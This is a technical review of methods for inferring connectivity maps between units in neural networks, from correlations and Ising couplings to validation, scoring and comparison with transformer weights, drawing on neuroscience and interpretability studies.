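Finally, correlation can miss a relationship between two units. If A is distributed symmetrically around zero and C is its absolute value, their correlation is zero even though A determines C. The relationship is even harder to detect if A and B are each on half the time, independently, and C is on when exactly one of them is. Every pair of units is then independent, so any score that considers only two units at a time must be zero, although A and B together determine C.

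### What partial correlation and Ising couplings repair

Partial correlation accounts for the other recorded units, and it corrects the common-source, indirect-path and cancellation examples. It also introduces a new error when two unrelated units feed a third. Let B and C be independent, and let

D = B + C + g

with all the variances on the right equal to 1. B and C have a correlation of 0, but a partial correlation of −0.5. If we know D, then a high value of B makes a high value of C less likely, because both would have pushed D up.

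| Arrangement | Units compared | Weight between them | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feeds B and C | B and C | none | 0.5 | 0 |
| A feeds B, B feeds C | A and C | none | 0.58 | 0 |
| A feeds B, and both feed C with opposite signs | A and C | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| B and C feed D | B and C | none | 0 | −0.5 |

In an artificial network, a researcher can use the order of the layers to avoid conditioning on shared targets. To test whether A feeds C, they can condition only on units that come before C, leaving out any that C might influence. The standard formula and Ising couplings do not make this distinction, because both condition on every other unit in the map.

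**Unrecorded units** cause errors in both methods. In the common-source example, partial correlation works only if the researcher records A, and it works only partly if the recording is noisy. If the noise has the same variance as A, the partial correlation of B and C falls from 0.5 to 0.33 rather than to 0. This matters for sparse autoencoder features because whatever their approximation misses goes unrecorded. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* describes a related bias in models of real neurons. When unrecorded activity is correlated over time, it distorts the estimated connections, and the distortion is worse when the neurons are strongly coupled.

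Partial correlation can fail when units depend on each other non-linearly, even if the researcher records every unit perfectly. Suppose A is normally distributed with a mean of zero, and B and C each equal A² plus a private input with the same variance as A². B and C correlate at 0.5. Neither correlates with A, so controlling for A linearly removes none of that correlation, and the partial correlation is also 0.5.

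Ising couplings do not reveal the connections in the example where C is on when exactly one of A and B is. The model uses only how often each unit is on and how often each pair is on together, so all three couplings are zero. Reducing activations to on or off also discards their size. If a strong activation of A makes both B and C more likely to fire than a weak one does, B and C remain associated after the model accounts for whether A is on.

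Calculating ordinary partial correlations requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible if the matrix is singular. The matrix is singular when there are too few tokens, but it can also be singular with any number of tokens if a deterministic layer has more units than independent inputs. In each layer of GPT-2, 3,072 neurons receive the same 768 numbers as input, so before the non-linear step their covariance matrix has rank at most 768. The non-linear step can make the matrix invertible, but the same 768 numbers still determine every neuron's activation.

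A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. This always gives an answer, though not necessarily a sensible one. Suppose that one unit copies the first of two independent inputs, another copies the second, and a third adds them. The first two units are independent, but after adding 0.01 to the diagonal, their partial correlation is −0.97, because once the third unit's value is known, either of the first two determines the other. Logistic regression has a similar problem when fitting Ising couplings. If other features perfectly predict whether a feature will fire, the best coefficients grow without limit, so their fitted size depends on the strength of the penalty the researcher chooses.

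Ising couplings also cannot represent direction, because the coupling from A to B always equals the coupling from B to A. *Network inference in the non-equilibrium steady state* (2016) considers networks whose units repeatedly update one another. In the standard version of this process, the network settles into the Ising distribution if connections are equally strong in both directions and no unit connects to itself. If the connections differ by direction, it settles into a non-equilibrium state instead. Connections between layers of an artificial network run only one way, so the couplings may still summarise which units vary together but cannot, in general, be used in place of the weights.

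### When the units are strongly correlated

To account for the other units, a method needs a model of how they affect one another, and no model of a real system is exactly right. *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) studied the consequences in simulated circuits of neurons. Das and Fiete built the circuits, so they knew every connection and could use the activity of every neuron.

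The neurons form a ring and all have the same pattern of connections. The weights vary with distance around the ring in a Mexican-hat curve. One number, r, multiplies all the weights, so Das and Fiete could strengthen the connections without changing which neurons they joined. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), weak connections resemble those of a sensory circuit, medium ones amplify sensory signals, and strong ones resemble those of a memory circuit.

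When its connections are strong, the ring produces activity patterns of its own, and neurons can become highly correlated without being connected. Das and Fiete found that even sophisticated methods tended to infer connections between these neurons, even with unlimited data from every cell. The cause was a mismatch between the network's actual behavior and the model the method used to explain it. The same kind of error appeared across a wide range of methods, according to Medical Xpress.

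A simplified calculation helps to explain why strong connections make this worse. Suppose the connections feed a pattern of activity back into the network at a fraction g of its strength. The pattern's total strength is then 1 + g + g² + ..., or 1 / (1 − g), times the original. With g at 0.5 the pattern doubles, and with g at 0.95 it becomes 20 times as strong. Every neuron in the pattern then correlates with every other, and the method has to infer the wiring from the small differences left after accounting for the pattern. A slight error in the model can be larger than those differences and may lead the method to infer connections that do not exist.

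Yoon (2025), in *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses*, tested methods for inferring connections on a similar simulated ring of 100 neurons. The simulation covered 8 minutes in 4.8 million time steps, and Yoon used the activity of all the neurons, generated in two ways. A generalised linear model, which predicts each neuron's activity from the recent activity of the others and treats the fitted coefficients as connections, recovered the weights with errors of 0.244 for one kind of activity and 0.238 for the other. These errors are adjusted for scale and position on the ring, and zero would be perfect. Yoon's own method, which uses a graph neural network, had errors of 0.061 and 0.049.

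Yoon also tried two methods that, much like independent component analysis, find shared patterns of activity. The correlations between neurons' roles in those patterns served as a rough substitute for connections. These two methods had errors between 0.76 and 0.80. All three comparison methods produced false connections between neurons that were weakly linked or not linked at all. The generalised linear model did so even though it predicted activity much better than a baseline that assumed a constant firing rate, so good predictions do not guarantee a correct map. Yoon's method shows that a more flexible model can remove much of the error, but it assumes that connections are equally strong in both directions, which is true of this ring but not of most networks.

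Das and Fiete suggest changing the network's activity rather than the inference method. A simple input that suppresses the network can push it far from its usual state, and recordings made then might give less biased estimates. With enough such data, they write, even simple correlations could do much better than sophisticated methods applied to normal activity. In the study's 2019 preprint, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, they also propose injecting strong noise.

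These experiments used recurrent networks, in which activity circulates, whereas a transformer passes activity forward through its layers, so the exact errors may not carry over. But the explanation requires only strong correlations and an imperfect model, and Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) presents the problem as a general one for strongly correlated variables. Language models have many strongly correlated units, because many units read the same residual stream and later layers receive much of what earlier ones wrote. Recording every unit in such a model is therefore not enough to make an inferred connection between two highly correlated units trustworthy.

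## What makes a second measurement independent, and how agreement is scored

A second measurement is independent of an inferred map to the extent that it does not share the map's sources of error. In the opening example, where A feeds both B and C, correlating B and C again on new text would produce the same false connection. Switching off B would expose the error.

Two measurements are independent only with respect to a particular error. Repeating a measurement on new text helps rule out chance patterns in the old text, but it doesn't rule out a common source inside the network that makes two parts look connected. Before counting two results as separate evidence, a researcher has to ask what could make both wrong.

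### What two measurements can share

Two measurements often share their inputs. A correlation and an Ising coupling use different formulas, but if a researcher calculates both from the same texts, those texts can skew both results.

Two measurements can also share a choice of units. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict the next step of a logical proof. From each model they extracted circuits, small sets of components that preserve a behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else. They then compared circuits from an ordinary model with those from a model trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The overlap was low, sometimes close to a random baseline, when they compared groups of connections, but much higher when they compared sets of attention heads.

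Much of the agreement on heads came from how the procedure handled ties. The overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu chose at random among heads with equal scores. A fixed rule, such as taking tied heads in the order the software lists them, tends to pick the same heads from both models. If all 1,024 heads in each model tied, listing order would give two identical top-ten lists, while random choice would give lists that share about 0.1 heads on average.

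When the units are sparse autoencoder features, two measurements can also depend on the same fitted autoencoder. If training merged river banks and financial banks into one feature, for example, the inferred map would connect this feature to both water and money, and ablating it would change predictions about both. The map and the ablation would agree, but a second autoencoder, trained from different starting values, might keep the two concepts apart.

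Labels cause similar problems. If a language model names a community based on the texts that activate it most, the name will almost certainly fit those texts, so it needs to be tested on texts that weren't used to choose it.

### Ranking the usual checks

The table lists the usual checks roughly from least to most independent.

| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
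| Repeating the analysis on resampled data | Chance correlations | Everything that affects all the samples alike |
| Using new kinds of input | Correlations peculiar to one collection of texts | Common sources in the network, poorly chosen units |
| Reading the weights | Lines between units with no path between them | Poorly chosen units, links that never matter in practice |
| Intervening on units | Common sources, wrong direction of influence | Poorly chosen units, effects that appear only on other inputs |
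| Using a network with built-in connections | Any error the method makes on that network | Errors that arise only in other networks |

Resampling tests only reliability, which is whether a procedure gives the same answer each time. In bootstrapping, a common form of resampling, the researcher draws texts from the original collection with replacement, recomputes the map, and repeats this many times. A connection that appears in only some of the maps is suspect, but one that appears consistently, as the one between B and C would, may still be false.

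Some published results change when the inputs are swapped for equivalent ones. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit, and so can paraphrasing the prompts that define a behaviour.

New inputs help when they break an association present in the old inputs. In the earlier example, recording only on computer code did this for the two code features.

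The weights contain no sampling error and do not depend on which texts the researcher recorded. But weights between transcoder features also contain the errors of the replacement model. Interventions rank higher because they measure influence directly, although they still depend on the chosen units and inputs.

The most independent evidence comes from test networks built with chosen connections, because researchers know the connections before recording any activations. Recovering those connections shows that a method works on the test network, but the method's map of a large language model still needs separate evidence.

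*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about circuits. It includes held-out data, interventions, comparison with null baselines, and stability across random seeds and tie-breaking rules. A sample explanation of a well-known language circuit met most of the criteria but lacked evidence of stability. Counting passed checks can mislead, though, because three forms of resampling protect less against a shared source of error than one well-designed ablation does.

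### Circular validation

Validation is circular when the same information influences both the map and its test. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues discuss a common form called double dipping, in which researchers use the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it.

They demonstrated the danger with brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task people judged whether each object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to choose voxels, small volumes of brain tissue, that responded differently between conditions. They split the scans only after choosing the voxels, using half to train a classifier and half to test it. The classifier appeared to identify the task more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

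The classifier did about as well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. Among many voxels, some will by chance differ between the tasks in the same way in both halves of the data, and the selection step had picked those. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and, in the real scans, for the task. The classifier could still identify the object's category from the real scans about 75% of the time, so the circular analysis had exaggerated a real effect for category and produced a false one for task.

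Kriegeskorte and colleagues also examined 134 brain-scan papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them. They do not conclude that all of these papers are wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result and some distortions are small.

Checking a connectivity map against labels can easily become circular when a researcher chooses the number of communities. Suppose a researcher tries five numbers, keeps the one whose communities best match a set of labels, and reports that match as evidence. If each attempt had a 5% chance of matching well by luck, and the attempts were independent, at least one would match well 23% of the time. Attempts on the same map are not fully independent, so the real chance would be lower, though still above 5%. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) used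 labels in this way to choose the number of clusters, although the ablation that followed was a separate test.

Selecting strong connections has a similar effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons whose average response to a manipulation is zero. If researchers group them by their activity beforehand, the quiet neurons appear to become more active, because some were quiet only by chance and would have returned to normal anyway. The strongest connections on a map usually weaken on new text for the same reason. If true correlations and sampling noise are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, pairs that measure 0.04 will average 0.02 the next time.

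A test that uses interventions can still be circular. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) warns against validating a circuit with the same ablations used to discover it. If a researcher keeps the ten units whose removal most reduces performance on 100 prompts, removing them will reduce performance on those prompts, but this doesn't show whether it would do so on 100 new ones.

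The usual remedy is to set some data aside before choosing anything, including the threshold and the number of communities. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also allow using the same data twice when the selection cannot influence the result under the null hypothesis, but they caution that this is harder to guarantee than it looks.

### Agreement with the network and agreement with the world

A map can match facts about the world without describing how the network works. If a map of a language model links the features for doctors and hospitals, it agrees with the fact that doctors work in hospitals, but that agreement is not evidence that either feature influences the other. A model may also contain a strong link between two unrelated concepts, and a correct map would have to show it.

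The distinction matters in biology, where researchers hope to use AI models to discover how genes control one another. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively. In these models, a cell corresponds to a text and its genes to tokens. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) presents an atlas of both models' features.

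For Geneformer, Kendiukhov recorded activations from 2,000 cells, or about four million gene positions, and trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the 18 layers. The autoencoders produced 82,525 usable features. To name a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and looked for biological categories that were unusually common among them. About 52% of the features matched at least one category across five databases.

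Kendiukhov then linked features that were active at the same gene positions more often than expected by chance, and ran a community-finding algorithm on those links. The algorithm found 141 modules in Geneformer, with 6 to 12 per layer, and 76 in scGPT. The modules in Geneformer's first layer matched recognisable biological processes, including cell division, immune signalling and metabolism.

This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the modules and their names come from overlapping information. Two features that are often active at the same gene positions tend to share many of their top 20 genes, and therefore to match the same biological categories, whether or not the model links them in any other way.

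The modules are also very broad. Between 95% and 98.5% of the features without a biological category shared a module with features that had one. But the modules covered at least 96% of all features, and Kendiukhov acknowledges that such sharing may be nearly unavoidable. About half of all features have a category, so a module of several hundred features is almost certain to contain some that do.

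Ablation gave a more direct result. Kendiukhov set 50 features in a late Geneformer layer to zero, one at a time, and compared the change in the output at genes in the feature's biological category with the change at other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and 60% of the features had a ratio above 2. In scGPT the median was 0.98, and no feature reached 2. Kendiukhov attributes the difference to a gap in the recordings that required using one made-up expression value for every gene.

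The Geneformer result shows that changing these features affects the output, but the evidence that the effects are specific is partly circular. Setting a feature to zero has a direct effect only where the feature was active, and the researcher chose the feature's category from the genes where it was most active. The ablation also used the same autoencoder that defined the feature, and that autoencoder left about 18% of the variation in that layer's activations unexplained.

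The most independent test used experiments on living cells, in which other researchers had reduced the activity of individual genes and measured the results. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on data from cells with one of 100 genes suppressed and checked which features changed. Of these genes, 48 were for transcription factors, which are proteins that turn other genes up or down. For each transcription factor, Kendiukhov tested whether the changed features favoured its known targets, using TRRUST, a database that lists many of them.

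At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, so the model's activations usually reflected a change in the cell. But the feature changes matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%. Kendiukhov had set a goal of at least 30%. If each factor had a 5% chance of matching by luck, we would expect 2.4 matches.

A poor autoencoder could explain the result, since Kendiukhov had trained it on a single type of cell. With a second autoencoder, trained on several tissues as well, the number of factors that passed rose to 5 of 48. However, none of the three that passed the first time passed again, which suggests that at least some of the successes were luck.

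| Evidence in the atlas | Result | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Modules match biological subjects | 141 modules in Geneformer, 76 in scGPT | Names and modules depend on the same active genes |
| Ablation affects a feature's own category more | Median ratio 2.36 in Geneformer, 0.98 in scGPT | The feature's activity also chose the category |
| Feature changes match known gene targets | 3 of 48 factors, then 5 of 48 with a second autoencoder | Incomplete database, few changed features |

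Kendiukhov concludes that the model itself is the bottleneck because it has learned which genes are active together but little about which gene controls which. The results fit this explanation, but an average of only 2.5 features changed per suppressed gene, so the test could easily miss weak or widely spread knowledge. Both autoencoders also had the same design. Even a perfect score would have measured the model's knowledge of biology without showing that any line between two features in the map was a real connection in Geneformer.

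### Scoring individual connections

When a reference list of true connections exists, a researcher can count four kinds of pair: connected or unconnected, and reported or not reported by the map. Three ratios summarise the counts:

precision = true connections reported / all connections reported

recall = true connections reported / all true connections

false positive rate = false connections reported / all unconnected pairs

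Recall is also called sensitivity or the true positive rate. The false positive rate can be low even when most of the connections in the map are wrong, because unconnected pairs usually far outnumber connected ones.

Suppose a network has 1,000 units, which form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs if direction is ignored. Suppose also that 1% of these pairs are truly connected, and that the method finds 90% of the connected pairs but wrongly accepts 5% of the unconnected pairs.

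| | Connected | Unconnected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 4,496 | 24,725 | 29,221 |
| Not reported | 499 | 469,780 | 470,279 |

Precision is 4,496 / 29,221, or about 15%, so about 85% of the lines on the map are false, even though the method classifies about 95% of all pairs correctly. For 90% of the lines to be true at the same recall, the method could accept at most about 0.1% of the unconnected pairs.

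The same numbers show why independence matters. Suppose the researcher checks every reported connection with a second method that has the same error rates, and keeps only those it confirms. If the two methods' errors are independent, 4,046 true connections and 1,236 false ones remain, and precision rises to 77%. If the second method repeats half of the first one's false connections, precision is only 25%. If it repeats all of the first method's decisions, precision stays at 15%, even though the methods agree perfectly.

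*Inferring Structure of Cortical Neuronal Networks from Firing Data* (Po, Houben and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in classifying simulated neurons, about 80% of which were excitatory and 20% inhibitory. The method recognised 88% of the excitatory neurons and 84% of the inhibitory ones, but its precision was 0.96 for excitatory neurons and only 0.64 for the rarer inhibitory ones.

All these ratios depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, so there is no need to choose one. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen connected pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unconnected pair. Random scores give 0.5, and perfect scores give 1.

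AUROC ignores how rare connections are. The example above gives one point on the curve, with recall at 0.9 and the false positive rate at 0.05. Joining this point to the corners with straight lines gives an area of 0.925, a high score even though the map's precision is only 15%. Magrans de Abril and colleagues therefore mention the precision-recall curve as an alternative for sparse networks. It plots precision against recall at every threshold, and random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of pairs that are connected, which is 0.01 here.

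The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a companion to the atlas, inferred connections between genes from scGPT's attention heads and compared them with TRRUST. When the number of cells rose from 200 to 1,000, F1 for the top-ranked connections, which combines precision and recall, fell in all nine runs, while AUROC, which measures how well all pairs are ranked, rose in all nine. For a researcher who wants to follow up the strongest connections, the extra cells made the results worse.

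Every score also depends on the reference. If a database omits half of the real connections at random, a map with a true precision of 80% will appear to have 40%. A database can also share the map's errors, for example if its compilers counted genes being active together as evidence of regulation. To check for this, Kendiukhov kept only the TRRUST entries that record whether a target goes up or down, because those require direct experiments. The average AUROC per transcription factor fell only from 0.692 to 0.682, so shared errors of this kind probably did not produce the result.

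### Scoring communities

The Rand index is the share of pairs of units on which two groupings agree, meaning that both put the pair in the same community or both put it in different communities. It uses pairs because community numbers are arbitrary, so counting the units whose numbers match would not measure agreement.

Suppose a map divides six units into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while a reference divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Both groupings put four of the 15 pairs together and keep six apart, so the Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67. But unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs.

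**The adjusted Rand index** corrects for this:

ARI = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (largest possible number − number expected by chance)

The map puts 6 pairs together and the reference puts 7 together. If someone reassigned the units at random and kept the group sizes, the expected number of pairs together in both groupings would be 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The formula uses the average of 6 and 7 as the largest possible number, so

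ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32

Identical groupings score 1, and random ones average 0.

**Adjusted mutual information** asks how much knowing a unit's community in one grouping reduces uncertainty about its community in the other. For communities i in the map and j in the reference, the mutual information is

MI = Σ P(i,j) × log₂( P(i,j) / (P(i) × P(j)) )

where P(i,j) is the share of units in both communities, and P(i) and P(j) are the shares in each. In the example it is 0.46 bits. The adjustment again subtracts the value expected by chance, which is 0.18 bits, and divides by the largest value minus the same amount. A common choice for the largest value is the average uncertainty of the two groupings, here 0.96 bits. This gives an adjusted score of about 0.36.

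Neither adjustment shows whether the agreement could be luck. To judge that, a researcher needs the full distribution of chance results, not only their average. With only six units, 40% of random reassignments match the reference just as well as the map does.

### Null models

A null model produces results that lack the information being tested but resemble the real ones in other ways. The properties it keeps fixed determine which explanations it can rule out.

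The simplest way to test whether communities match a set of labels is to shuffle the labels among the units and recompute the score many times. This preserves the community sizes and the number of units with each label, but not how the labels are distributed across layers. Suppose that each community is one whole layer, and that each layer has its own label, shared by all its units. The adjusted Rand index is 1, and shuffling labels across the network brings it close to 0. Shuffling only within layers leaves it at 1 every time, because the map shows no structure beyond the layers.

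A researcher might divide texts by subject, infer a separate map from each group, and choose the map that best matches the labels. That map may match better than one inferred from all the texts partly because it was the best of several attempts. To measure this effect, the researcher can divide the texts at random into groups of the same sizes and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best map.

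For ablations, the natural comparison is a random group of the same size from the same layers. Early layers can affect all later layers, so ablating a group from an early layer may do more damage than ablating a random group from the whole network. The experiments with independent component analysis suggested that the groups should also be similarly active. *MechRL* (2026) uses a version of this test for connections, replacing a circuit with a random one of the same size to see whether the particular connections matter or only their number.

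Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, warns about null models that are too weak. If a null model leaves out something researchers already know, almost any related finding will look significant, and researchers can mistake a known fact for a discovery. Rubinov estimates that this problem affected more than 3,000 network neuroscience studies over a decade, and recommends null models that match all the important known features and are otherwise as random as possible.

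In one comparison with TRRUST in Kendiukhov's companion study, a map based on correlations between genes had an AUROC of 0.76. Random maps that kept each transcription factor's number of connections reached 0.69. Since guessing gives 0.5, knowing only which factors have many connections accounts for almost three-quarters of the map's improvement over guessing.

Simple properties of single genes did even better at a related task, predicting which genes would change when researchers suppressed another gene. Scores from Geneformer's attention heads and ordinary correlations both had an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Three measures that ignore which gene was suppressed, such as how much a gene's activity normally varies, scored between 0.81 and 0.88. Adding the attention scores to these measures did not improve the predictions.

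The number of random controls limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose that a researcher ablates a community and m random groups, and the community does the most damage. If it were no different from the others, each of the m + 1 groups would be equally likely to come first. The community would therefore do so by luck with probability 1/(m + 1). More generally, if b of the random groups do at least as much damage as the community, the rank-based p-value is

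p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Since b cannot be negative, p cannot be less than 1/(m + 1), however large the community's effect is. With five controls, the smallest possible p is 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. A researcher who tests 20 communities and divides the usual 0.05 threshold equally among them needs at least 399 controls for each.

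Researchers with few controls often report a z-score instead, which is the community's distance from the average control in standard deviations. This avoids the limit by assuming that the controls follow a normal distribution, but it requires an estimate of their spread, which is unreliable with only a few values. For a community two standard deviations above the average of five controls, a standard normal table gives a p-value of about 0.02, but accounting for this uncertainty raises it to about 0.07. The z-score can also become very large if the controls happen to lie close together. In Xu's study, five controls with very little spread produced a score of 36.

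## Comparing the map with the network's weights

A network's weights can reveal errors that new recordings would only repeat, but they can rarely be compared with an inferred map as they are. The map has a score for every pair of units, while most weights do not directly connect two of those units. The researcher first has to build a second graph from the weights, which involves its own choices.

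### Weights between adjacent layers

The simplest method suits networks in which each layer feeds only the next. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied it to image classifiers in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They linked neurons in adjacent layers and used the absolute value of the weight between two neurons as the strength of their link. In convolutional networks, they treated each filter's whole output as one unit and added up the absolute values of the weights from one unit to another.

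To look for communities, they divided each network into 12 groups by spectral clustering and scored the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ (strength of the lines leaving the group / strength of all line ends in the group)

The sum runs over groups, and lower is better. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by one line, each triangle has seven line ends and one line leading out, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. If one group instead holds only the two units of one triangle that aren't on the joining line, and the other group holds the remaining four units, the n-cut is 2/4 + 2/10, or 0.7. In a network with no structure, divided into 12 equal groups, about eleven-twelfths of each group's line ends would lead to other groups, so the n-cut would be about 11. Filan and colleagues' untrained networks with four hidden layers scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

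A clustering algorithm can exploit any unevenness in the weights, so a lower n-cut after training isn't enough to show that training organised the network. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights and the number of zeros, but changes which neurons each weight connects.

Most trained networks had a lower n-cut than before training, but many were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Small networks were usually more clusterable than their shuffled versions if they were trained with dropout, which silences random units during training. Medium-sized networks mostly were not, unless they were trained with both dropout and pruning. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were each more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Whether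 a network's weights contain communities therefore depends a good deal on how it was trained, and a functional map may show clear communities that the weights don't contain.

Filan and colleagues also trained networks on a task with two separable parts. Each input showed two small images side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. For comparison, other networks saw two images from the same class and had to name that class. The adding networks were more clusterable relative to shuffled versions of their own weights, which fits the idea that separate computations leave separate groups of weights. The result doesn't establish that any particular group handled the left or right image. Hod and colleagues later lesioned clusters found using weight graphs and clusters found using activation correlations.

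Absolute weights also depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose that a neuron replaces negative sums with zero. Doubling its incoming weights and its bias, a constant added to the sum, doubles its activation. Halving its outgoing weights then cancels the change, so the network gives the same output for every input. In the weight graph, however, the lines into that neuron are now twice as strong and the lines out of it half as strong. A correlation map would not change, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Some disagreement between the two graphs can therefore come from the arbitrary scale of the stored weights. Multiplying the incoming weight by the outgoing one avoids the problem, since the doubling and halving cancel.

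### Weights across the residual stream

Products are necessary in a transformer anyway, because its units are connected through the residual stream. The virtual weight V = d · e, introduced earlier, is the dot product of d, the vector one unit writes to the stream, and e, the vector a later unit uses to read from it. For a sparse autoencoder or transcoder feature, d is the decoder direction, and for a transcoder feature, e is the encoder direction.

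Neurons in many recent language models have two lists of input weights, called "up" and "gate". The neuron's activation is

a = σ(gate · x) × (up · x)

where x is the input and σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to about zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that such a neuron has a simpler description when it is strongly active. If the two factors have similar sizes, the neuron responds mainly to the direction up + gate when its activation is positive, and to up − gate when it is negative. They therefore count each neuron as two units. To estimate the link from an earlier neuron, a researcher can multiply its output weights by either of these directions.

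This covers only direct links at the same token. To reach a later token, the signal must pass through an attention head, which transforms the list d with its own weights and scales the result by an amount it recomputes for every text. Models also rescale the stream before each layer uses it. The product for such a path therefore shows a possible link, but the link's strength on a given text still depends on activations.

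Large products can also link units that are never active together. Suppose one feature fires only on Chinese text and a later one only on computer code, and their virtual weight is 0.9. On Chinese text, the first feature pushes the second upwards, but other inputs keep the second far below its firing threshold. On code, the first feature is inactive. The link therefore never affects a prediction, so training, which adjusts weights to reduce prediction errors, can leave it in place.

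Such links arise by chance when many directions share a limited space. If 10,000 writing directions and 10,000 reading directions, each of length 1, were chosen at random in a stream with 256 entries, a typical product would be within about 0.06 of zero. But there are 100 million pairs, and about 30 would have a product beyond ±0.31. A researcher who listed the strongest links would find these chance links at the top. The interference weights that Turner and colleagues found in their tiny language model are a real example of this problem.

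A strong product can still be informative when the two features never co-activate. The Chinese and code features, for example, might both become active in a program with Chinese comments, and the link could then matter. An activation map made from ordinary text would not show this link, so the map and the weights can differ without either being wrong.

*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper without experiments, argues that claims about a transformer's graph mean little until the researcher specifies how they built it, including the units, the inputs, the treatment of signs and direction, the null model, and the behaviour the graph should help to predict. It also proposes a middle ground between comparing weights and intervening on the network. This measure is the average squared sensitivity of one component to tiny changes in another. Unlike a product of weights, it depends on which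 neurons are active for each input. But because it only captures the effect of tiny changes, it may not predict what happens when a researcher switches a component off.

### Co-occurring features and their directions

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that fire together also have similar decoder directions. The work dates from 2024, before most of the transcoder studies. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model.

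The researchers ran 50,000 documents through the model, taking at most 1,024 tokens from each, and divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens. They counted two features as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block. From these counts they calculated phi and four other scores for every pair, then grouped the features by spectral clustering.

When Li and colleagues divided the features into two groups, one held features active mainly on code and mathematics, and the other held features active on English prose. When they used three groups, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. They call the groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. A block covers a sizeable part of a document, so lobes of this kind mostly reflect the types of document a feature appears in.

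The researchers compared the co-occurrence groups with the decoder directions in two ways. First, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is the product d · d′ when each direction has length 1, and measured how well the two groupings agreed using adjusted mutual information. Second, they trained a logistic regression on 80% of the features to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its decoder direction, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Their accuracy score gave each group equal weight, so the classifier could not do well by always guessing the largest group. Of the five co-occurrence scores, phi gave the best match to the directions in both comparisons.

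Li and colleagues ran a separate null test for each comparison. For the mutual information, they shuffled the labels of the direction-based groups. The real score was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled scores. For the classifier, they replaced the decoder directions with random directions of the same length. The real score was 74 standard deviations above the scores from random directions.

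These numbers rule out luck, but they are a poor measure of how closely the groupings match. With 16,000 features, random agreement varies so little that even a weak match can be many standard deviations above chance. If each method had produced two equal groups, an adjusted mutual information of only 0.06 would be about 954 standard deviations above chance, yet the groupings would agree on only about 64% of the features, compared with 50% for unrelated groupings. The actual scores, which Li and colleagues present in charts, are a better guide to the strength of the relationship.

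The null tests also don't rule out ordinary explanations. For example, features that fire often might resemble one another in both direction and co-occurrence. Shuffling labels only among features with similar firing rates would test this.

Two features with almost the same decoder direction have almost the same virtual weights to every later unit, since d · e and d′ · e are nearly equal. Similar directions are therefore evidence of shared targets, but not of one feature feeding the other, which is impossible here because both describe the same point in the network. The directions also depend on the activations, because training fitted the autoencoder to them. The result connects two properties of one autoencoder, and would be more convincing if it held for directions taken from the model's own weights.

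### Matching units by weights, then by activity

Shabalin and Piotrowski came closer to such a test by comparing transcoder features with real neurons. They first looked for what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder directions both resemble those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the analysis. Across 13 publicly available transcoders, neuron features typically make up a small share of all features but a much larger share of the active ones, often around half in the later layers.

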